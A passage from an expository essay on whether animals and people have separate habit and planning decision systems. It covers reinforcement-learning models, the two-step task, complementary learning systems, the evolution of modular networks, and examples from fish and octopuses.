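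A double dissociation can misleadingly suggest two systems, as the example with judgements of plausibility and validity showed. But even if the prelimbic cortex just increases the influence of the expected food within a single system, and the infralimbic cortex decreases it, the rat still presses when that influence is zero. Something else must be making it press, and that looks like a second method of choosing.

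Killcross and Coutureau suggest that habits depend on a deeper area, the dorsolateral striatum, and that the infralimbic cortex lets them override planning. The infralimbic cortex would then be part of the arbitration between habit and planning, and probably not the habit system itself. Tran-Tu-Yen, Marchand and colleagues (2009), in *Transient role of the rat prelimbic cortex in goal-directed behaviour*, argue that goal-directed behaviour needs the prelimbic cortex only for a time. The review *Goals and Habits in the Brain* accepts the double dissociation as a strong case but argues that the two kinds of control probably depend on each other in a healthy animal. It adds that researchers don't agree on which part of a monkey's or a person's brain corresponds to the rat's infralimbic cortex.

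The same experiment also hints at a third system. After filling up on a food, rats in every group made fewer visits to the tray where it used to arrive, regardless of how much training they had received or which brain area was damaged. Approaching a place that signals food is typical of the Pavlovian controller described earlier. Panayi and Killcross (2018), in *Functional heterogeneity within the rodent lateral orbitofrontal cortex*, report a result that fits this idea. Rats with lesions in the lateral orbitofrontal cortex no longer adjusted properly when a cue predicted a devalued food, but they still adjusted their lever pressing.

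### The two calculations

Learning theorists usually treat habit as model-free choice and planning as model-based choice. In a common version of the model-free method, the animal stores a value *Q* for each act and revises it after each experience:

$$Q_{new} = Q_{old} + \alpha\,(r + V_{next} - Q_{old})$$

Here *r* is any immediate reward, *V_next* is the highest stored value among the acts available afterwards, and *α* is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1. The term in brackets is the prediction error, which is how much better the outcome was than the stored value implied. The full rule also discounts later rewards, but this makes little difference over a few seconds.

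Suppose a rat has a stored value of 0.5 for pressing the lever and 0.8 for visiting the tray once a pellet has dropped. The learning rate *α* is 0.2. Pressing brings no food by itself, so the reward *r* is 0, but it leads to a situation worth 0.8. The prediction error is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, and the lever's value rises to 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.56. The rat can make this update without representing that the lever produces a pellet.

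A model-based rat instead works out the value when it needs it. Suppose it has learned that pressing delivers a pellet 90 per cent of the time and that it can then eat the pellet, which is worth 1. It looks ahead through both steps and gets

$$Q(\text{press}) = 0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0 = 0.9$$

If the model-based rat now stops wanting pellets completely, their value falls to 0, and the same calculation gives 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0 = 0, so it can stop pressing at once. The model-free rat still has a stored value of 0.56 for the lever.

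Even delivering the unwanted pellets wouldn't correct the model-free rat immediately. On its next press, the tray's stored value is still 0.8, so the lever's value rises to about 0.61. The tray's value falls to 0.64 only after the rat reaches the tray and finds a worthless pellet. Because 0.64 is still above the lever's value, the second press raises the lever's value slightly again. The lever's value starts to fall only on the third press.

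### Letting the more certain system decide

If a brain calculates values through both habit and planning, it needs a way to choose between the results. *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) proposed that the brain uses whichever estimate is more certain. In this model, each system keeps a range of possible values for every act, and the system with the narrower range supplies the estimate.

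The planning and habit systems become uncertain for different reasons. Planning uses each new fact at once, but each extra step it looks ahead adds some error, because a brain can't follow every possible sequence of events. Habit relies on stored values, which avoid that error but are updated slowly, one step at a time. Both systems also have to forget old experiences, because the world may have changed since then.

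A simplified version with invented numbers shows how much this explains. Let *n* be the number of recent experiences that are still relevant, and *d* the number of steps to the food. Suppose the uncertainties are

$$u_{\text{planning}} = \frac{0.2}{n} + 0.003\,d, \qquad u_{\text{stored}} = \frac{0.6}{n}$$

Suppose also that only the latest 100 experiences count, and that a rat with two levers divides them equally between the two.

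| Act | *n* | *d* | Planning | Stored value | In control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lever, early in training | 10 | 2 | 0.026 | 0.060 | Planning |
| Lever, after long training | 100 | 2 | 0.008 | 0.006 | Stored value |
| Tray, after long training | 100 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.006 | Planning |
| One of two levers, after long training | 50 | 2 | 0.010 | 0.012 | Planning |

Long training turns lever pressing into a habit, but visits to the food tray stay sensitive to the food's value, and so does pressing when two levers lead to two different foods. Daw, Niv and Dayan set out to explain this pattern, though they admit that the evidence about the tray is less persuasive than the rest. The tray visits could be Pavlovian anyway.

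In Daw, Niv and Dayan's model, both systems serve the same goals, which they contrast with theories in which an impulsive or emotional part interferes with a rational one. On this view, a rat that keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer wants is acting on a reasonable estimate that is out of date. They assumed strict separation between the systems mainly to keep the model simple. A brain could look a few steps ahead and then use stored values for the rest, as many chess programs do, and they suggest comparing uncertainties at each step to decide whether to keep looking.

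### Planning only when it is worth the time

Certainty isn't the only thing an agent might care about. Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, apply the general idea that thinking should pay for itself. In their model, the habit system answers at once, and planning takes a fixed time *τ*. While it plans, the animal misses the rewards it could have been earning, at an average rate *R̄*. It therefore plans the value of an act only if

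$$\text{VPI}(a) > \bar{R}\,\tau$$

where VPI, the value of perfect information, is how much the animal can expect to gain from knowing the act's exact value.

Suppose a rat's habit system values lever A at 0.6 and treats lever B as equally likely to be worth 0.4 or 0.7. B averages 0.55, so without planning the rat should choose A. If planning revealed B's exact value, the rat would switch to B half the time and gain 0.1 when it did, for an average gain of 0.05. If planning takes two seconds and the rat could otherwise earn 0.02 a second, it misses 0.04 of reward by planning, so planning is worthwhile. At 0.03 a second it would miss 0.06, and it should act on habit. With more practice, B's possible values might narrow to 0.5 and 0.6. Neither is better than A, so knowing B's exact value can't improve the choice, and the rat stops planning.

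In the simulations by Keramati and colleagues, a simulated animal trained for 40 trials changed its behavior sharply when the food lost its value, while one trained for 240 trials didn't change at first. The second animal's planning time had dropped to zero after about 100 trials. This fits what rats do in mazes: they often pause at a fork and look one way and then the other, but they do this less as they learn the maze.

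The time-based and uncertainty-based models make different predictions about a choice between two levers that lead to different foods. In Keramati and colleagues' time-based model, long practice should produce a habit if one food is better than the other, because one lever soon becomes clearly better and more information wouldn't change the choice. If the foods are equally good, even a little remaining uncertainty could change the choice, so planning continues. In Daw, Niv and Dayan's uncertainty-based model, the foods' relative value doesn't affect which system takes control.

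Keramati and colleagues' model assumes that planning gives perfect information, which they accept is sometimes false. Its arbiter decides when to plan using only the habit system's uncertainty. Suppose someone tells a woman that a familiar coffee machine now dispenses soup. Hearing this doesn't make her habit system less certain, so nothing in the model prompts her to start planning, even though planning has just become much more useful.

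### The two-step task

Experimenters can't give healthy people the brain damage that they give rats, so they need a task in which the two calculations lead to different choices. *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) introduced one that many others have used since. Seventeen people each made about 200 pairs of choices. The first choice was between two symbols. One led to a pink screen 70 per cent of the time and a blue screen 30 per cent of the time, and the other did the reverse. On either screen, people chose between two more symbols, each with a chance of winning money that drifted slowly, so people had to keep learning.

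The informative trials are the ones that take the rare route. Suppose someone picks the symbol that usually leads to pink but lands on blue and wins. A simple model-free learner becomes more likely to make the same first choice, since a reward followed it. A model-based learner should become less likely to, because the other symbol is the better way back to blue. If the best option on each screen was worth 0.4 and the win raises the blue one to 0.6, the two first choices are now worth

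$$0.7 \times 0.4 + 0.3 \times 0.6 = 0.46 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.3 \times 0.4 + 0.7 \times 0.6 = 0.54$$

The task therefore predicts these effects on the chance of repeating the first choice:

| Last trial | Model-free | Model-based |
|---|---|---|
| Usual route, win | Up | Up |
| Usual route, no win | Down | Down |
| Rare route, win | Up | Down |
| Rare route, no win | Down | Up |

People's choices showed both patterns. A win made them more likely to repeat their first choice overall, but whether the route was usual or rare also mattered. A model that combined both kinds of value fitted better than either alone, with a median weight of 61 per cent on the model-free values and 39 per cent on the model-based ones. Ten of the 17 people showed the model-based pattern and seven of those also showed the model-free one, so the mixture wasn't only an average over two sorts of people.

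The brain scans gave less support to the idea of two separate systems. Daw and colleagues expected activity in the ventral striatum to follow model-free prediction errors, even in people whose choices were partly model-based. Instead, it reflected both calculations, in proportions that matched people's choices, and they concluded that this challenges the idea of a separate model-free learner. A year earlier, *States versus Rewards* (Gläscher, Daw and colleagues, 2010) had reported distinguishable brain signals for the two kinds of learning. Both findings could be right if different areas do some of the learning and a common area combines the results.

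*Heuristic and optimal policy computations in the human brain during sequential decision-making* (Korn and Bach, 2018) reports a similar mixture in a different task. People had to survive five "days" in a virtual forest by deciding each day whether to forage or wait. They mostly followed a rule of thumb based on the chance of success that day, but the best plan for all five days also influenced them. They took longer to decide when the rule and the plan favored different choices, which suggests that they were computing both at the same time.

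### Muddled models

The pattern that counts as model-free may have another cause. Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare say in *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?* that they first noticed this when their participants' choices fitted neither method. They suspected that people had misunderstood the task, so they replaced its abstract symbols and probabilities with a story about causes and effects. In one version, people played musicians who visited genies on two mountains to earn gold coins. To the researchers' surprise, the evidence of model-free learning disappeared.

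In *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, Feher da Silva and Hare (2020) report that people given better instructions made mainly model-based choices, with little if any simple model-free influence. They also simulated purely model-based agents with the wrong model of the task, whose choices could look like a mixture of the two systems. For example, someone might believe that the first symbol affects her luck directly, as well as which screen she reaches. After a win, she raises her estimate of that symbol, whichever screen it led to, and plans accordingly. Her choices then show the model-free pattern although she is planning throughout.

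The standard analysis can go wrong for other reasons too. *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results* shows that slight changes to the task can greatly alter the patterns that both methods predict. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* compares model-free learning with another possible explanation of the results, that people repeat sequences of actions. Someone who treats "first symbol, then the left-hand option" as a single unit may repeat the whole unit after a win, and the first choice will look model-free.

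But the effect of better instructions may be smaller than it seemed. Feher da Silva and Hare's two experiments with new instructions had 24 and 21 people. Researchers in Madrid registered their plans in advance and repeated the genie version with 59. They again found a mixture of model-based and model-free learning, even after leaving out people who had failed questions about the rules. *Active inference and the two-step task* reanalyses several data sets and finds that Feher da Silva and Hare's two are much more model-based than the rest. So misunderstanding probably accounts for some of the apparent model-free learning, but it is hard to say how much.

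The task also may not measure habits. Gillan and colleagues (2015) found that people's model-free scores on it didn't predict how they did in a devaluation test. Economides and colleagues (2015) found that people became more model-based with practice, whereas rats trained to press a lever become more habitual. Some of those people may have misunderstood the rules at first and worked them out later. Whatever the reason, the same caution applies to research that uses the task to measure habit, such as *Maturation of striatal dopamine supports the development of habitual behavior through adolescence*, which uses a version with spaceships and the same 70 and 30 per cent routes.

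### Where are the human habits?

The obvious remedy would be to give people the devaluation test, but it has been surprisingly hard to train people into habits that the test can detect. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit et al., 2018) reports five attempts with different tasks, including one modelled on the main earlier success. Longer training did not make people less sensitive to the value of the outcome in any of them.

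People may still have habits. A person in a laboratory who has just heard that a snack is now worthless has good reason to think before responding, and usually has time to. Hardwick and colleagues (2019) gave people days of practice at pressing certain keys for certain symbols, then changed which keys were right. With enough time, people pressed the new keys. When they had to respond very quickly, they often pressed the old ones. So they had formed a habit, but planning could usually stop it if they had time. If that is typical, de Wit and colleagues' failures may show more about how attentive people arbitrate between habit and planning than about whether they form habits.

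Another possibility is that researchers have been looking for the wrong kind of habit. Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig, in *Habits Without Values* (2019), propose that habits don't depend on reward. Each time an animal does something in a situation, the tendency *H* to do it there again becomes stronger:

$$H_{new} = H_{old} + \alpha\,(1 - H_{old})$$

Each press also weakens the tendencies to do other things. If the habit strength *H* is 0.5 and the learning rate *α* is 0.1, one more press raises *H* to 0.55, whether a pellet, nothing or an electric shock follows. Rewards still matter, because a separate goal-directed system uses them to choose acts, and the acts it chooses often enough become habits. If this is right, an act can become habitual even if it was never especially rewarding, as long as something keeps making the animal repeat it.

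On Miller and colleagues' view, model-free learning isn't a theory of habit, because it keeps track of values. The two-step data offer weak support for this view. Daw and colleagues found that, besides the effects of winning and of the route, people tended to repeat their first choice regardless of reward. This repetition could also have other causes, such as saving effort. If Miller and colleagues are right, a failure to find model-free learning in people wouldn't tell us whether they have habits.

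### Two systems, one or more?

In *Beyond Dichotomies in Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Anne Collins and Jeffrey Cockburn object to the two-way division itself. They argue that "model-free" and "model-based" describe algorithms, and that researchers have been too quick to treat them as names for parts of the mind. Both algorithms need much of the same information. A rat using a model-free algorithm still has to recognise that it is in the box, tell one lever from another and know that a pellet is a reward. Several processes may supply this information, and any of them can change how an animal learns without being specific to either algorithm. For example, someone who keeps the last few results in working memory may learn very quickly from rewards without planning. An experimenter who fits only the two algorithms to that person's choices will have to attribute this learning to one or the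 other.

One method between the two is the successor representation, which stores predictions about where an act leads but not how good the result is. A rat that used it would remember that pressing leads to a pellet 90 per cent of the time, and multiply this by whatever a pellet is worth now. It would pass the devaluation test without looking ahead step by step. But if it learned separately that pellets no longer reach the tray, its stored prediction would be out of date, and it would keep pressing. People showed something like this pattern in two experiments, where they adjusted more readily when rewards changed than when the sequence of events did. Passing the devaluation test therefore rules out a plain stored value but doesn't prove that an animal plans.

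A quick, automatic response also doesn't show how the agent acquired it. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) makes this point about artificial agents, which can look up a stored policy whether it came from planning or from trial and error. A brain could likewise plan a response once and store it.

Recent work has focused more on how people change the balance between habit and planning than on whether the two are separate systems. In *When models matter*, Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can learn from the demands of their surroundings which kind of control to use, and conclude that these demands do guide the choice. A sensible arbiter between two systems would produce this result, but so would a single system that had learned how much to rely on each kind of information.

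The evidence favours at least two decision systems in rats. Planning and habit choose actions by different methods, each can control lever-pressing when brain damage disables the other, and a plan can survive while a habit that contradicts it controls behaviour. The Pavlovian pull towards food could reasonably be counted as a third system. These findings don't require habits to use model-free values, because the same damage would spare or remove a habit built by repetition alone.

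The case is weaker for people, and it depends on what the brain does after calculating values. If the 2011 model is right, the brain adds model-free and model-based values together and then compares the acts. By the criterion for arbitration given earlier, that is one decision system with two sources of estimates, much like the simulated animal that added up the estimates of its four learners. Hardwick and colleagues' experiment suggests otherwise, because a practised response that occurs before the person can stop it happens without waiting for a comparison of values. People may well do both, combining several estimates when they have time to choose and acting on a habit when they don't.

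## Why would evolution produce several systems?

If rats have separate systems for habit and planning, evolution must either have favoured the division or have failed to remove it. One explanation is that several systems are the better design, because no single system could do all their jobs well. The other is that evolution can only modify what already exists. On this view, it added planning to brains that already ran on habits and could not redesign them from scratch. Both explanations could be partly true, since an old system may survive because it has found a new use. A designer would have reason to copy the division under the first explanation and to ignore it under the second.

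### Jobs that don't mix

In *The Evolution of Multiple Memory Systems*, Sherry and Schacter (1987) asked whether evolution should be expected to produce several memory systems or a single one that grows more flexible. They expect several wherever there is *functional incompatibility*, meaning that the features that make a system good at one job make it unable to do another. They count two memory stores as separate systems only if the stores work by different rules, much as separate decision systems must use different methods. Holding different information or occupying different parts of the brain is not enough.

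Most insects have two kinds of eye, and both help to keep the insect level in flight. The compound eyes see fine detail but respond slowly. The ocelli, small eyes on the front of the head, focus light behind the retina, so they produce only a blur. But they respond quickly to a change in average brightness, such as when the insect tilts and one of them dips below the horizon. A single eye with both detail and speed would be better, but detail and speed need different wiring.

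Memory in birds is a similar case. A white-crowned sparrow learns songs only between about 8 and 56 days after hatching, and only those of its own species. A marsh tit may hide several hundred pieces of food a day, each in a different place, and collect them days later. If the tit stored hiding places by the sparrow's rules, it would remember only those from a few weeks of its youth, and it would keep going back to them after it had emptied them. If the sparrow learned songs by the tit's rules, it could pick up other species' songs at any age and keep replacing its own. Tits are songbirds too, so their brains have to handle both kinds of memory.

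Even memory for the same kind of sound can follow two sets of rules. Adult great tits no longer learn new songs to sing, but they still learn their neighbours' songs, which helps them recognise intruders.

Sherry and Schacter think people and other primates have a similar division between skills and memories of single events. A skill depends on what stays the same from one occasion to the next, while the memory of an event depends on what was different about it. The patient H.M., who could form almost no new memories of events after brain surgery, learned to trace a shape in a mirror at a normal or nearly normal rate, even though he claimed that he had never tried it before.

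Sherry and Schacter also explain why an animal doesn't have a separate system for every job. An existing system can often take on work it didn't evolve for, as human memory does with telephone numbers and driving. Biologists call this *exaptation*. Feathers are a standard example, since they probably kept animals warm before they were of much use for flight. Functional incompatibility therefore predicts a new system only where the existing ones can't do the new job.

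How different two jobs must be before separate systems are worthwhile depends on how much a single compromise system would lose. Del Giudice and Crespi (2018) argue in *Basic Functional Trade-offs in Cognition* that improving a system in one way typically makes it worse in another, and describe trade-offs among performance, efficiency, robustness and flexibility. If a single system could do both jobs nearly as well as two specialists, the resources needed to build and run a second could easily outweigh the gain.

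An agent could also have several memory systems but only one decision system, which might consult one memory for songs and another for hiding places before choosing what to do. The division between memory for skills and memory for events is more relevant to the number of decision systems, because a habit links a situation directly to an action.

### Learning at two speeds

*Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* (McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly, 1995) makes the most detailed case for functional incompatibility, starting from a puzzle about amnesia. Damage to the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, disrupts memories of recent events but can leave much older ones intact. The older memories must therefore depend on another part of the brain, probably the neocortex, its folded outer layer. McClelland and his colleagues asked why the brain doesn't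 store everything in the neocortex from the start.

A simple calculation shows part of the difficulty. Suppose a bird estimates how often a certain kind of bush has berries, and revises its estimate *E* after each visit:

$$E_{new} = E_{old} + \alpha\,(x - E_{old})$$

Here *x* is 1 if the bush had berries and 0 if it didn't, and *α* is the learning rate. If a share *p* of bushes have berries, the estimate eventually varies around *p* with a standard deviation of

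$$\sqrt{\frac{\alpha}{2-\alpha}\;p(1-p)}$$

Let *p* be 0.7. With a learning rate of 0.5, the estimate is typically off by about 26 percentage points, because the last few visits dominate it. With a rate of 0.02, it is off by only about 5 points, but each visit moves the estimate only 2 per cent of the way to what the bird found. Slow learning is therefore good for general patterns but bad for remembering that a particular bush had a hawk behind it. Faster learning doesn't help much with remembering the hawk either, because even at a rate of 0.5, any one visit makes up less than 1 per cent of the estimate after six more.

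The problem is worse in a network that stores all its knowledge in the same connections. McClelland and colleagues repeated a simulation by the psychologist David Rumelhart, in which an artificial neural network learned facts about plants and animals, such as that a robin can fly. After each fact, the network's connections changed slightly to reduce its error. The facts were mixed together, and after 500 passes through the whole set, the network represented the two birds (a robin and a canary) similarly, the two fish similarly, and all the animals quite differently from the plants. In a further test, the network learned only one fact about sparrows, that a sparrow is a bird. It then correctly answered other questions about sparrows wherever robins and canaries had the same answer.

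McClelland and colleagues then taught the trained network that penguins are birds that can swim but can't fly. When they presented only these facts, over and over, the network learned them quickly but began to treat all the other animals, and to some extent the plants, as if they could swim and couldn't fly. When they mixed the penguin facts with the old ones, the network learned about penguins much more slowly but lost hardly any of its earlier knowledge.

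Psychologists call the sudden loss of old knowledge *catastrophic interference*. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen had found a more extreme case in 1989, when they trained a network on a task that people had already been tested on. The task was to learn one list of word pairs, then a second list that paired the same first words with new second words. People who have mastered the second list can still recall more than half of the first, but the network lost virtually all of the first list before it got any of the second list right.

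Researchers soon found ways to reduce the interference, mostly by making the network represent each item with a more distinct pattern, so that a change for one item had less effect on the others. But overlapping patterns are what allowed the network to apply its knowledge of robins to sparrows. Removing the overlap protects the old facts but loses this generalisation. The two requirements conflict, so fixing one algorithm won't solve the problem.

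McClelland and colleagues propose that the brain meets both requirements by having two learning systems. The hippocampus stores each event quickly. It later reactivates the event many times, including during sleep, and each time the neocortex changes a little. The neocortex therefore receives new events mixed with old ones, as the network did when it learned about penguins without losing its earlier knowledge. Consistent with this proposal, hippocampal neurons that fired together while a rat explored a place tend to fire together again when it rests or sleeps afterwards. The proposal also fits two studies in which rats whose hippocampus was damaged within a day of an experience performed at chance on a test of memory for it, while rats damaged later did much better. Delaying the damage wouldn't have helped if the brain had made both a short-lived copy and a lasting one at the start.

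A single slow network would avoid interference if it kept practising the old facts along with the new ones, but it would need somewhere to keep those facts in the meantime. Because that store would have to record each fact after a single experience, it would be a second learning system.

The theory is a good argument for two ways of learning, but one decision system could use the results of both. Planning in particular may need both kinds of learning. A walker planning a route has to remember that a bridge is closed after hearing it once, and she also needs general knowledge about bridges that took her years to acquire.

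### Modules from cheap wiring

A brain might also divide into parts because the nerve fibres that connect it take up space, use energy and delay signals. All three drawbacks increase with the length of the fibre. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, tested whether such drawbacks were enough to make evolving networks *modular*, meaning that they consist of clusters with many connections within them and few between them.

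The networks received input from an artificial retina with four pixels on the left and four on the right. Certain patterns on each side counted as objects, and the network had to report whether both sides contained one. In each of 50 runs, a population of 1,000 networks evolved for 25,000 generations. The better networks left more offspring, with random changes to their connections. In one version of the experiment, only performance affected reproduction. In the other, having fewer and shorter connections also helped, but this counted only a quarter of the time.

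Clune and colleagues measured modularity by the share of connections that fall inside clusters, minus the share one would expect in a random network with as many connections:

| | Performance only | Performance and cheap connections |
|---|---|---|
| Typical modularity | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Typical share of correct answers | 98% | 100% |
| Runs with left and right inputs in separate clusters | 0% | 56% |
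| Generations to adapt from "both sides" to "either side" | 65 | 3 |

Penalizing connections improved performance even though it added a constraint. Clune and colleagues suggest that networks with fewer connections have fewer values to set correctly, and that a harmful mutation does less damage in a modular network. Modular networks also adapt faster, because the two detectors can stay as they were when the task changes from "both" to "either". But the modules were at first a by-product of the penalty on connections. Faster adaptation can't have caused them here, since the task never changed while they were evolving.

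Another possibility is that mutation tends to produce modules whether or not they are useful. *The elements of flexibility for task-performing systems* (2022) endorses the suggestion that modularity needs both this kind of bias and selection that reinforces it. In Clune and colleagues' experiment, selection was enough to produce modular networks. Making mutations ten times more likely to remove a connection than to add one didn't produce them by itself. This result doesn't rule out other biases, such as the copying of whole genes, which the simulation left out.

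In these networks, one module processes the left side of the image and the other the right, and the network combines their outputs into a single answer. The modules are therefore specialised parts of a unified architecture rather than separate decision systems. Penalising connections also made networks somewhat more modular on a task that needed information from every pixel at once. Finding modules in a brain therefore doesn't show that its tasks come in separate pieces, much less that it has several ways of choosing.

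### When a second copy pays

Seoane (2020), in *Fate of Duplicated Neural Structures*, asks a simpler question, which is when a brain should keep two copies of a circuit that do the same task. In his model, a circuit that works brings a benefit *b*, and each copy fails with probability *ε*. A copy costs *k*(1 − *ε*) to run, so more reliable circuits are more expensive, and coordinating two copies costs *c*. One copy is then worth (1 − *ε*)(*b* − *k*) on average. Two copies are worth *b*(1 − *ε*²) − 2*k*(1 − *ε*) − *c*, because they bring the benefit unless both fail. The second copy is worth having when

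$$(1-\varepsilon)(b\,\varepsilon - k) > c$$

If *b* is 1, *k* is 0.05 and *c* is 0.1, the second copy is worth having only when each copy fails between about 17 and 88 per cent of the time. At lower failure rates the first copy rarely needs a backup, and at higher rates the second is too unreliable to serve as one.

The result changes when several circuits must all work before the animal gets any benefit. Suppose a new skill needs ten circuits, each of which fails 10 per cent of the time. With one copy of each, all ten work only 35 per cent of the time. With two copies of each, every circuit has at least one working copy 90 per cent of the time. If the benefit grows with the number of circuits, as Seoane assumes, the second copies raise the value per circuit from about 0.30 to 0.71 after costs. For ten unrelated tasks with the same failure rate and costs, they lower it from about 0.86 to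 0.80.

Copies of one circuit use the same method, so they are backups rather than separate decision systems. But Seoane speculates that the copies could diverge, as duplicated genes sometimes do. One copy of a gene can keep doing the old job while mutations change the other, which sometimes acquires a new function. If circuits diverged this way, evolution could reach a design with two methods in small steps, because the second circuit would already be useful as a spare.

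### The makeshift mind

The psychologist Gary Marcus defends the other explanation in his book *Kluge* (2008). A kluge is an engineer's word for a clumsy solution that works well enough. Marcus thinks the human mind is full of kluges because evolution modifies what already exists, which doesn't always lead to the best design. He gives the human spine as a physical example. It evolved from the spine of four-legged animals, and it gives many people back pain.

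He borrows a comparison from the neuroscientist John Allman, who once visited a power station that used pneumatic controls, vacuum tubes and computers side by side. The station could never shut down long enough to replace everything, so each generation of engineers had added new technology to the old. An animal lineage can't stop for a rebuild either, because every generation has to survive and reproduce.

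According to Marcus, evolution added a newer deliberative system to people's old reflexive one. He points out that deliberation tends to fail when people are tired, stressed or distracted, which is often when they need it most. An engineer who had planned the two systems together would be unlikely to design them this way. The failure under stress might still be good design, since deliberation is often too slow to be worthwhile then, but this doesn't explain the failure when people are tired, because tiredness can last all day without making decisions more urgent.

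The control of movement resembles Allman's power station. The simplest nervous systems lay just under the skin, as they still do in jellyfish and their relatives. Vertebrates have reflexes in the spinal cord, a brain stem that produces the rhythms of walking, chewing and breathing, and higher centres that start voluntary movement. According to Seoane, newer structures took over tasks from older ones without replacing them. The newer centres came to control the older ones, some of which became simpler.

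But a layered brain isn't necessarily a makeshift design. In *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy*, Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2015) found that networks penalized for their connections also evolved a hierarchy of modules inside modules. Networks without that penalty didn't, even when the task itself was hierarchical. The brain's layers could therefore have evolved because they require fewer connections, as well as because newer parts were added to older ones.

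The phrase "can only add" is also too strong, because evolution can remove what an animal no longer needs. Some fish that live in dark caves, for example, have lost their eyes. Neural tissue uses a lot of energy, so an old decision system that did nothing useful should shrink over many generations. If an old system hasn't shrunk, then probably either it is still useful or later systems have come to depend on it.

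### Can an explanation from good design be wrong?

Ernest Davis and Marcus have also criticised the opposite explanation, in a commentary on Lieder and Griffiths's proposal that psychologists should study people as rational users of limited computing resources. One of their complaints is that such explanations are too easy to produce. When behaviour looks irrational, an inventive theorist can nearly always assume some limit or penalty that would make it the best available.

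The earlier example with imagined trials shows how this could happen with the number of systems. The best number was one, two or three, depending on how much an extra system added to the burden of selection. A researcher who can't measure this burden in people could choose its value after seeing the data, and so could explain any of the three numbers as optimal.

Lieder and Griffiths reply that they use bounded optimality to find good hypotheses in an enormous space of possible mechanisms, not to justify irrational behaviour. A researcher works out the best use of some assumed resources, compares it with what people do, and revises the assumptions if the two don't match. The method can be useful even if people turn out not to be optimal.

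Another commentary, *Resource-rational analysis vs. resource-rational humans* (Rahnev, 2020), accepts the method but argues that it sometimes turns into a claim that people really are resource-rational. Rahnev points out that people tend to give too little weight to probabilities they have been told. A good fit to their choices doesn't show whether they are making the best possible decisions from distorted estimates or poor decisions from better ones. For a real test, he wants researchers to fix every quantity in the model for each person beforehand, which very few papers do.

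Lieder and Griffiths agree that their method couldn't prove that people are resource-rational, even if they are. This answers Davis and Marcus but weakens the case for the design explanation. If bounded optimality is only a way of finding hypotheses, showing that two systems would be optimal under some plausible assumptions about the time and effort that thinking takes doesn't show why people have them. Someone would also have to measure that time and effort independently.

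### A central selector

An animal with several decision systems still has only one body to act with. A hungry, thirsty rat that switches between seeking food and seeking water every half second will get neither. In *The Basal Ganglia: A Vertebrate Solution to the Selection Problem?* (1999), Peter Redgrave, Tony Prescott and Kevin Gurney proposed that vertebrates settle such conflicts with a central device, the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain. Their output neurons normally fire all the time and inhibit the centres that produce movement. On this proposal, each competing system sends the basal ganglia a signal that reflects how urgent its action is, and the basal ganglia stop inhibiting the action with the strongest signal.

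Redgrave and colleagues argue that a central selector saves wiring. If *n* systems compete by inhibiting each other directly, each needs a connection to every other one, which makes *n*(*n* − 1) connections. If each has one connection to the selector and one back, they need only 2*n*. Ten systems would therefore need 90 connections in the first design and 20 in the second, and an eleventh would add 20 more in the first and two in the second. Selection for less wiring, which split Clune and colleagues' networks into parts, could therefore also favour connecting parts through a central selector.

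This is good evidence that vertebrates need unified action, but weaker evidence for a single decision system. By the criterion for arbitration given earlier, a selector that just picks the most urgent request doesn't evaluate acts, so the systems that send the requests make the choices. But the basal ganglia also learn which actions have led to reward, and they include the part of the striatum that seems to support habits in rats. To that extent, the selector may evaluate acts itself.

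Language disorders may show what can go wrong when two similar circuits aren't coordinated. Language usually depends mainly on one half of the brain, and Seoane reports that language disorders are more common in people whose language areas are more symmetrical. One possible reason is that two circuits that could each produce speech interfere with each other, though the symmetry and the disorders might instead have a common cause.

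### The fish and the octopus

Some actions bypass the central selector. Most fish have two very large neurons called Mauthner cells, one on each side of the hindbrain. Signals from the ear reach them by a short path. When one fires, it makes the muscles on the opposite side of the body contract, and the fish bends into a C shape and turns away from the sound. The bend begins within about a hundredth of a second. Each cell also helps to inhibit the other, because if both fired, the fish would stiffen instead of turning.

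The Mauthner system counts as a small decision system with its own trigger because it uses information to choose between escaping left and escaping right, by its own method and without waiting for the rest of the brain. Fish can still escape from a sound after researchers destroy their Mauthner cells, but they often start later, so other circuits can do the same job more slowly. The difference in speed is almost enough by itself to determine whether the fast or slow circuits control the escape.

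Such a simple system can be exploited. The tentacled snake, which hunts fish, lies in a J shape and twitches part of its body just before it strikes. Kenneth Catania showed in 2009 that the twitch usually makes the fish turn away from the snake's body and towards its mouth. The reflex survives because, at least for most fish, real threats are much more common than this trick.

An octopus divides its decisions differently. About two-thirds of its roughly 500 million neurons are in its arms. In 2001, Germán Sumbre and colleagues cut the connection between an octopus's arm and its brain, then stimulated the arm. It extended almost exactly as an intact arm does when the animal reaches for something. The brain apparently doesn't need to work out the movement in detail, much as D.F. didn't need to consciously work out the angle of her wrist when she posted the card.

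An arm can do more than carry out instructions, however, since a severed one will still grip an object that touches its suckers. Yet the arms don't constantly grab each other. Nir Nesher and colleagues found in 2014 that severed arms didn't grip octopus skin, though they did grip arms with the skin removed. A chemical in the skin seems to switch off the reflex, so the arms avoid one conflict without a central selector. Intact octopuses did sometimes take hold of severed arms, which suggests that the brain can override the chemical's effect.

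The brain can also direct an arm by sight. In 2011, Tamar Gutnick and colleagues reported that octopuses learned to guide an arm through a transparent maze to food that they could see but that the arm couldn't taste on the way. An octopus therefore seems to combine central choices with several local triggers. It can do this because its arms can search eight holes at once without getting in each other's way, whereas a fish can turn its body in only one direction at a time.

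### Which evidence would separate the explanations?

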